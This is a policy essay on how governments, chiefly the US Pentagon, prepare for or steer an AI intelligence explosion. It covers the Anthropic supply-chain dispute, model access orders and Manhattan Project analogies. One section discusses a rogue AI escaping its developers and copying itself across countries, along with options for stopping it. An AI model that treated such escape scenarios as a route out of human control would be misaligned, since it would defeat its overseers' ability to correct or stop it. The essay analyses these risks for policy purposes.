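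Plans also need to cover cases where nobody knows who is attacking. Officials could mistake an attack by an escaped AI for one by China and retaliate against China. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise, saw identifying the attacker as a key need for this reason. The new US-China incident channel might help if both governments used it.

Resilience means that networks and forces keep working when something goes wrong. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the case for acting early in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He argued that AI automates both the repair of software and attacks on it, so whoever uses it first has a large but temporary advantage. A country that repairs its systems before others attack them is far safer, whether AI favours attack or defence in the long run. This is a good argument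 for preparing because the repairs would be worth making even if AI improved only gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

Forces that rely on AI also need to be able to operate without it, or at least without a distant data centre. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says that Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. He told Congress that the Pentagon plans to build "data centers in a box", small enough to move by truck or ship and able to work with no outside connection. These would help if an enemy cut off the cloud, but not if the AI inside them were the problem, so commanders would also need ways to fight with the AI switched off.

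Some people hope to go much further and protect a country's infrastructure against superintelligence itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on designing practical safeguards of this kind. The essay points out that such defences would protect against an escaped superintelligence and also against a state or company with an obedient one. This is an advantage over safety work inside a single laboratory, which does nothing about someone else's AI. But defenders would have to anticipate attacks that people might never think of, and power grids and hospitals already struggle with ordinary criminals. Hardening would more plausibly delay a successful attack than make a country safe.

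### Stopping an AI that has escaped

If an AI escaped its developers' control and copied itself onto computers in many countries, nobody could simply switch it off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses that one country might in principle carry out quickly and alone: detonating a nuclear weapon far above the ground to create an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics; shutting down the global internet; and using a specialised "tool AI" built to fight the rogue one.

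He found none of them reliable. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), all three involved massive uncertainties, catastrophic collateral damage and prohibitive practical barriers. The main problem with the first two is that an escaped AI would depend on the same electricity and communications as everyone else, so a measure broad enough to reach every copy would also disrupt water supplies, hospitals and the armed forces. Tool AI might be more selective, but it would have to be powerful enough to beat the rogue system while staying under control, a problem its builders would already have failed to solve once.

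The study was preliminary and looked at only a few options. Cooperation between governments and cloud companies to find and remove individual copies would be slower, but might do far less damage. The findings suggest that governments should focus mostly on the period before an AI spreads. They can rehearse shutting down particular data centres, agree beforehand on who may order a shutdown, and require laboratories to limit what their systems can reach. A president with only last-resort options will probably hesitate to use any of them until the AI is everywhere.

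### Five problems that pull against one another

A plan that works well against one danger may be harmful against another. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd set out five national security problems that AGI would create:

1. One country might get a wonder weapon before the others.
2. The balance of power might shift towards the countries that make the best use of AGI, even without a decisive weapon.
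3. People without expert training might be able to develop weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act as agents in their own right, outside human control.
5. The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, whether or not anybody achieves it.

The two most popular grand plans each deal with part of this list. In an interview with RAND, Mitre said that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes perfect sense if the aim is to keep the American lead, but might spur China to race and so add to global instability. A moratorium until developers can control their systems would deal with the danger of a rogue AI, but might let another country race ahead and turn the technology into weapons. He concluded that a sensible strategy should not focus on any one of the five.

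Smaller measures can conflict too. If laboratories keep their models secret, terrorists and foreign spies have a harder time obtaining them, but rivals must guess how far the work has gone and may assume the worst. Letting foreign inspectors in would calm those fears, but it would also make theft easier. Putting the newest AI into every headquarters would help a country keep up with its rivals, but a misbehaving system could then do more damage.

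Preparation usually causes fewer of these conflicts, but it can still cause some. A country whose networks can survive any attack can also attack others with less fear of retaliation, and its rivals will notice. Mitre's minimum programme is cautious. He told RAND that leaders should understand what current AI can do, so that it doesn't surprise them, and should let cyber operators experiment with the best models. Leaders can do both without deciding which of the five problems is the most serious.

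### What the United States has done

The American measure that best fits the definition of preparing is a Pentagon steering committee. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced by Senator Mike Rounds, proposed it as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The U.S. Congress passed a version that December in the annual defence act, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress made the name vaguer and dropped Rounds's definition of AGI, but it also broadened the committee's duties to include a policy on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and asked the committee to consider how people could override them.

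The Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the services sit on it. It must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against its use. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

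It is not clear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had established it, and no later source seems to settle the question. The Pentagon does not have to announce such things, so the committee may have been set up and met without public notice. In March, Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, but there is no public account of one.

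Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before its report was due. As Basumallik and colleagues note, Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon. They may hand the work to subordinates who can write a report but cannot settle disputes between the services. Congress probably would not have created the committee if nobody had believed AGI was possible, so it passes the test for preparing, but it is unclear whether it has left anyone better prepared. The law also does not mention recursive self-improvement; only Banks's letter asked the committee to study it.

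The Pentagon has put much more visible effort into today's AI. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for planning campaigns, and told officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any internal rule not required by law. The public text never mentions AGI, though a classified annex might.

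Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant agreement between offices rather than AI that does what its developers intend, but either way he favours speed over checking. A different section of the defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, but not until June 2027. A model released on the day the act became law could be in use for more than 16 months before then. The assessments will also be required only for systems with at least 500 users, so they could miss a very powerful system used by just a few specialists.

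This strategy is mostly about adopting AI, and the Pentagon would have good reason to pursue it even if no one expected an intelligence explosion. It also has some value as preparation, since Mitre wants operators to learn what the best models can do. The same is true of a June 2026 presidential directive that Edwards (2026) describes in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The directive aims mainly to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but one of its four pillars requires that their systems be steerable and controllable.

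The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is closer to preparing for an intelligence explosion, at least in what it studies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among the force's members, and quotes Trump as saying it will ensure that America "continues to lead the World". According to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating it. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

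Those subjects overlap with several of the five problems, and the last could include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Clayton also said the group had set out a path for dialogue with the leading laboratories, which could provide warning if the laboratories shared their internal measures of progress. But the group's stated purpose is to keep America in front, which gives it a reason to play down findings that would slow the country down. If its 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's.

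The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is less relevant than its name suggests. In November the department gave this name to its existing AI office, led by Cameron Stanley. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's programmes and contracts continue as before. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

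On 30 September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, which says that the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and that the command should reach its first operating capability by 1 October. The command would need legislation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate some powers without it. A force that can buy and adapt drones quickly would be better placed to use whatever more advanced AI invented. That benefit is indirect, and the lessons of recent wars are enough to explain the command.

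The budget shows the same priorities. The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for AI computing for fiscal 2027, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). It also wants to raise spending on its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, more than 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Strikingly, Congress set aside no money for the one committee whose job is to think about AGI. Preparation should cost far less than drones, so a funding gap alone would not be damning.

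The House defence bill for 2027 would create a programme to report and analyse AI incidents across the defence department, according to MeriTalk's May article *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The programme would mostly collect everyday failures, but over time officers could learn from these records what normal misbehaviour looks like, which they would need to know to recognise something worse.

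### China, Britain and other allies

No public Chinese or allied document seems to match Section 1535, which orders senior officers to plan for AGI. Some parts of the section, such as warning and contingency planning, have civilian equivalents. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. But he was speaking about AI risks in general, and it is unclear what part the Chinese armed forces would play.

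Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, including some that could contribute to loss of control. It probably gives British ministers better technical warning than most governments have. But it is part of the science ministry, and the armed forces' best-known AI plan is a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. That plan, from the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, is another example of adopting AI rather than preparing for an intelligence explosion. The Canadian workshop's call to prepare for superintelligence came from a think tank and does not commit the Canadian government to anything.

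Smaller allies are unlikely to lead a race to superintelligence or to stop one, so preparing is the response most open to them. They would depend heavily on Washington for warning unless they had their own access to American companies.

### Why institutions respond late

The US response to the discovery of nuclear fission shows how slowly a government can act on a clear scientific warning. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium atoms had split. The news soon reached physicists everywhere, and some saw at once that fission might lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi briefed US Navy officers in March 1939, but the Navy provided only $1,500 for research.

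In October 1939, President Roosevelt received a warning letter from Albert Einstein, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, and set up a small advisory committee on uranium. By Szilard's account, an Army officer at its first meeting said it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee got $6,000 for experiments. Britain moved faster after Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their findings to the American committee, but its chairman locked the papers in his safe. In August 1941, a visiting physicist discovered that the other members had not seen them. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October, and in August 1942 the Army created the Manhattan District to build the bomb.

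Three years and eight months passed between the discovery and the Army's takeover. It took ten months to form a committee, two more years to reach a serious decision, and another ten months to bring in the Army. By comparison, ten generations of AI went by in less than three years in the explosive case above.

There were good reasons for much of the two-year delay. Until Frisch and Peierls did their calculation, many physicists thought a bomb might need tons of uranium, and the United States was not yet at war. The rest of the delay came from a part-time committee that had little money and whose chairman kept important news to himself. The AI Futures Steering Committee could easily have the same weaknesses. But AI does not need an Einstein to bring it to the president's attention, because officials use it every day and the heads of AI companies visit the White House.

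Political scientists disagree about how armed forces overcome this sort of inertia. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, argues that armed forces are large bureaucracies that dislike uncertainty and rarely change much unless they lose a war or civilians intervene. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to invest in fighters for air defence when many of its leaders preferred bombers. Stephen Peter Rosen replied in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that civilians can seldom impose such changes in peacetime. He argued that change comes from respected senior officers who develop a new idea of how to win and create a path to promotion for the younger officers who adopt it. Admiral William Moffett did this for naval aviation in the 1920s, long before anyone had proved in battle what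 aircraft carriers could do.

If Posen is right, the civilian pressure from Section 1535 could work as long as Congress keeps it up. Rosen's theory implies that the committee is unlikely to achieve much unless some officers can build careers on the problem. The drone command comes much closer to meeting that condition, since the November memo required its planners to give the services directions on career fields and ratings for robotics within days. No comparable career seems to exist for officers who specialise in warning of an intelligence explosion.

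Both theories mostly concern new ways of fighting, which officers can test in exercises and show to their superiors. Officers would have much less to show for an intelligence explosion until it had begun. The kind of change Rosen describes also takes about as long as junior officers need to become senior ones, so most of the early pressure to prepare would have to come from civilians, even if he is right about peacetime change in general.

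### Awake but still in bed

Danzig told ChinaTalk in July 2025 that the Pentagon was well aware of AI and didn't need a wake-up call: "What they need to do is to get out of bed." He was complaining about slow adoption, which has since sped up. Michael told the Senate in May 2026 that 1.4 million people had used the department's AI platform within a few months, compared with 80,000 users of AI before it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported Stanley as saying that the figure had reached two million a week by September. User numbers are weak evidence of whether anyone is using AI well, but they do show that the Pentagon no longer ignores the technology.

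Danzig would probably count much of this as preparation. When Teddy Collins, a former Biden White House official, asked him how the Pentagon should divide its limited attention between today's AI and far more powerful future systems, Danzig chose today's AI. He is sceptical of AGI as a concept, expects progress to be uneven, and worries that people will use the wait for a miracle technology as an excuse to put off hard work. He said people once wrongly thought that nuclear weapons had made strong conventional forces unnecessary. He thinks the best way to prepare for an unpredictable future is to build expertise and relationships with the leading companies now.

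He is right about cyber defence, which takes the same work whether or not an explosion is coming. Relationships with the companies could also provide early warning. But a department can adopt every new model within 30 days and still not know what to do when one escapes, or when a laboratory reports that its research has suddenly sped up. Adoption can even make this worse, because officers who depend on a system will be reluctant to switch it off. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained in September that the Pentagon could be very good at assessing the risk of runaway AI but had so far avoided doing so, as Népszava reported, citing Politico. That month, Stanley responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is an argument against stopping, but it leaves open what the Pentagon would do if something went wrong while it carried on.

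The charge still holds for preparing, though classified plans could prove it wrong. The missing work would be cheap, since a few dozen people could track the companies' internal measures of progress, agree on trigger points with them, and rehearse the first week of a crisis with the officials who would manage it. If the steering committee's report names the people responsible for these jobs, the committee will have done more than its public record so far suggests. Congress will have 11 months before the committee expires to ask for something better if the report contains only principles for adopting AI responsibly.

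## Taking control of development at home

If a government only prepares for an intelligence explosion, AI companies decide whether their systems should build their own successors, and how fast. A government can also steer development by making some of those decisions itself. The US government intervened in its AI industry several times in 2026, but hardly any of these interventions concerned recursive self-improvement.

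### Six forms of control

Steering can mean anything from signing a contract to taking over a company. The table runs from the least state control to the most.

| Form | What officials decide | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and contracting | Which systems the government uses, and how its own versions behave | Whether to sell, and what to build next |
| Security rules and access to models | How the company guards its models, and when government testers see them | What to build and, if testing is voluntary, when to release it |
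| Limits on users | Who may use a finished model | Research and training, unless the limits cover its own staff |
| Legal compulsion | Which orders the company fills first, and what it must report | Ownership, profits and most design choices |
| Central state-led project | The goal, budget, sites, secrecy and use of the results | Daily work as a contractor |
| Nationalisation | Everything, including who runs the company | Nothing |

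As a customer, a military can ask AI companies to change their products. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, an American news outlet, learned this through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, which also produced the records on Anthropic, Google and xAI behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. An army has an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to it. But a customer's influence is limited when its contract is small relative to the company. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, while the company's reported valuation later passed $900 billion, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

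Officials who test a model learn about it but don't necessarily gain the power to act on what they learn. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and conducts cyber operations, runs voluntary tests of advanced models. A company can decline to take part or ignore the results.

A stronger option is to compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders first and hand over information. In 2023, President Biden used it to order developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove limits on its Claude models. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to retrain a product rather than just deliver it sooner.

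A government can own part of a company and still control very little. The United States paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on the board. By contrast, a Chinese state-backed fund got a board seat when it bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021. Asked whether the US government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump told TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June he had called a partnership with the companies "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

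China also has more legal power over its developers. They must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and a 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to assist intelligence work. There seems to be no public evidence of a central Chinese project to build AGI, though one could exist in secret.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. It barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

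Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Noury (2026) writes in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that no American company had received this designation before. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors to stop using them in defence work. Hegseth had gone further on X, declaring that nobody doing business with the Pentagon could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

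The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

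The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt that the company meant well, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered hostile or deceptive conduct, not a supplier's honest enforcement of its own restrictions.

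The majority's reading goes well beyond AI. The National Law Review points out that almost any online software could qualify, because its supplier can change it with an update or cut off a customer who hasn't paid. Officials could therefore use the law to pressure domestic companies whose terms they dislike.

The ruling still gives the Pentagon no say in what Anthropic builds. The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and keep it out of defence contracts, but other federal departments can use it. The ruling may have a larger effect on other developers. Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might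 lead to a designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

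### The June access order

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, the Commerce Department took two of them off the market anyway.

The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same system except that Fable has extra safeguards for public use. Officials feared that users could get around those safeguards and use Fable to find weaknesses in software. On 12 June they ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It then shut off both models for everyone rather than try to separate its users by nationality. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic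 Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

In late June the government let about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government did so because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them.

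Officials in effect decided whether Anthropic could sell a finished product at all, although their order formally covered only who could use it. They lifted the ban once the company had made safety commitments. This is close to licensing, but without published standards for developers to meet. The order may also have affected research, since it cut some of Anthropic's staff off from its newest models.

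The NSA may have lost access too. Baton Rouge Post's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* republished a story by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which attributed the claim to the New York Times. This is weak evidence, but shutting the models off for all customers could easily have cut off the NSA. Allied governments would have been in the same position. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that British intelligence already had access to an earlier version of Mythos through the AI Security Institute. An ally that depends on American models for warning or defence can lose the newest ones overnight, over an issue that doesn't involve it.

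### Agreements with the other developers

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection on classified networks. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counts Oracle as an eighth. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", which sounds like the term Anthropic had rejected. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that guardrails were "negotiable".

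Some of the companies negotiated limits on military use of their AI. OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said another agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

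These limits look a lot like Anthropic's. The Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who could enforce them, since it accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Without the full contracts, it is hard to tell whether the other companies gave up that power or just worded their terms more tactfully. Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon's position, because it can replace one that refuses. Michael said it would have been irresponsible to rely on a single company.

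Meanwhile, Axios reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's models. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency and that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Neither the agency nor the company has confirmed this, and it is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations. If the reports are right, the NSA was relying on a supplier that another part of the department was describing in court as a danger to national security.

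### Safety, access or advantage

The dispute with Anthropic was mainly about access. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use a model it had bought, and it punished Anthropic for refusing. The classified agreements were also about access, but their larger purpose was military advantage. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported that Michael said openly he wanted to give American forces an "unfair advantage".

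Safety was a more important motive in June. But the order covered only foreigners, even though an American criminal could have exploited weak safeguards as easily as a foreign spy. Officials may have cared mostly about keeping the technology from other countries, or they may have used export law because it was the quickest tool they had.

None of these measures dealt with how much AI research AI should do, or how fast. Most of them fail the test for responses to an intelligence explosion, because the government had ordinary reasons to take them. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend something more ambitious when it reports.

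For now, companies decide the pace of AI development. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and safety. He also proposed that developers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, according to the Ukrainian outlet Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). Such a waiting period would be a direct attempt to steer an intelligence explosion.

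### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the state to do much more. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, so the government would not have to nationalise them. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its big weapons contractors, and the most important researchers would move to a secure site.

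The forecast follows from two of his other beliefs. One is that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The other is that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their work. A government that believed both would be very reluctant to leave superintelligence to a start-up.

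The Free Press quotes his prediction that "national security forces not seen in half a century will be unleashed" before the end of the decade. As of the end of November 2026, he has been partly right. AI companies work on classified networks, and the government has shown that it can take a model off the market within hours. But no merger, secure research site or joint project is publicly known.

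Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, but some of the evidence so far is against his prediction. The Pentagon drove away a leading developer instead of drawing it into a national effort. Asked in September about government ownership of AI companies, Michael said "I hope not" and added that "we don't want government to get in the middle", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also criticised what he considered extreme views about AI causing human extinction. Aschenbrenner expected officials to take over because they would come to believe in superintelligence. If Michael is typical, many of them don't yet, though a frightening enough demonstration could change that quickly.

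### Two official plans

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for a central project. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The details were closer to contracting and compulsion than to the secret government laboratory that the comparison suggests. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the things they need. DX is the highest priority in the American defence supply system, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

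The report gave little argument for the proposal and little evidence that China was running such a race. Congress is free to ignore the commission. Just over a year after the report, Congress created the Pentagon committee to study AGI, but it did not create a programme to build it.

The Genesis Mission is less of a state project than it sounds. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, and use it to train AI for research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

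The Genesis Mission is a science programme in which the companies take part as partners. The order does not mention AGI, take control of any company or limit what companies may build, and it provides no money of its own. Better AI for designing chips or materials could still speed up an intelligence explosion indirectly, and the government would gain staff who know how to run large AI systems. A future president could build on that.

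### How the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project was highly centralised, but the government did not nationalise the companies involved. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and soon got authority to use the highest wartime priority rating, equivalent to today's DX rating. The government owned the plants and the uranium, set the goals and controlled what people could know. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb 34 months after Groves took over.

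One important weakness of the Manhattan Project as a precedent for AI is that companies already have the researchers, data centres and models, and millions of people use their products. In 1942 no company had a bomb programme to interrupt, and the government was the only possible customer. A government AI project would have to take over work in progress, which could slow that work down.

The delay might erase most of the American lead. Amodei's estimate of that lead, usually no more than 6 to 12 months, is close to Senator Slotkin's. If moving people to secure sites and checking their backgrounds stopped research for six months, the United States would lose at least half of that lead. Some researchers might also refuse to move. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Groves faced a similar problem when the Army planned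 to make the Los Alamos scientists officers. The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

### Security and the domestic race

A central project could keep its models in a few guarded buildings, disconnected from the internet, and vet everyone who worked there. This would probably make theft harder, but not impossible. Groves divided the work on the atomic bomb so that most people knew only their own part, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Government agencies still lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA.

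Strict vetting can also keep out people the project needs. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. A rule like the June order would have barred him from using the newest equipment. The government could require better security at private laboratories without taking them over, so security alone is a poor reason to centralise.

The argument about domestic competition is better. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are only a few months apart, which makes their race with one another tighter than their race with China. If three of them with equal numbers of chips merged into one project, it could spend half its computing power on safety and still have 1.5 times as much for improving AI as each company had before. This would support Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives time for safety.

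But the project could also use all of its chips to go faster. Its leaders would decide how to use them, and they would have been told to beat China. Groves had no domestic rivals, but he did not slow down. He built plants for several methods of making bomb material at once because he didn't want to lose time by choosing the wrong one.

A national project would also be more likely than three quarrelling companies to spur China to race. Mitre saw this danger in any crash programme. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme to catch up. A rival that thought it couldn't catch up might turn to sabotage instead.

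### Authority and care

Supporters of centralisation say that nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and that a lawful government should make decisions about a technology this dangerous. Even Michael, who opposes government ownership, warned against giving too much power to a small group of AI executives. But a president cannot seize companies at will. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress.

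A project can have legal authority and still receive little oversight. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, but only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. When Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, asked about the project's plants, the Secretary of War asked him to drop the matter, and he agreed. He received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

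The Manhattan Project's safety record is also mixed. Its scientists took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to calculate it, and they faced no pressure from investors. But secrecy created other dangers. In his lecture *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were handling and stored uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. A visiting scientist noticed, but the Army let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's staff only after Los Alamos insisted.

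Secrecy also hid acts the public would have condemned. From April 1945, doctors working for the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. The full story did not come out until the 1990s. Scientists with doubts found it hard to reach anyone who could act on them. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on known terms. Groves held on to the petition, and Truman apparently never saw it.

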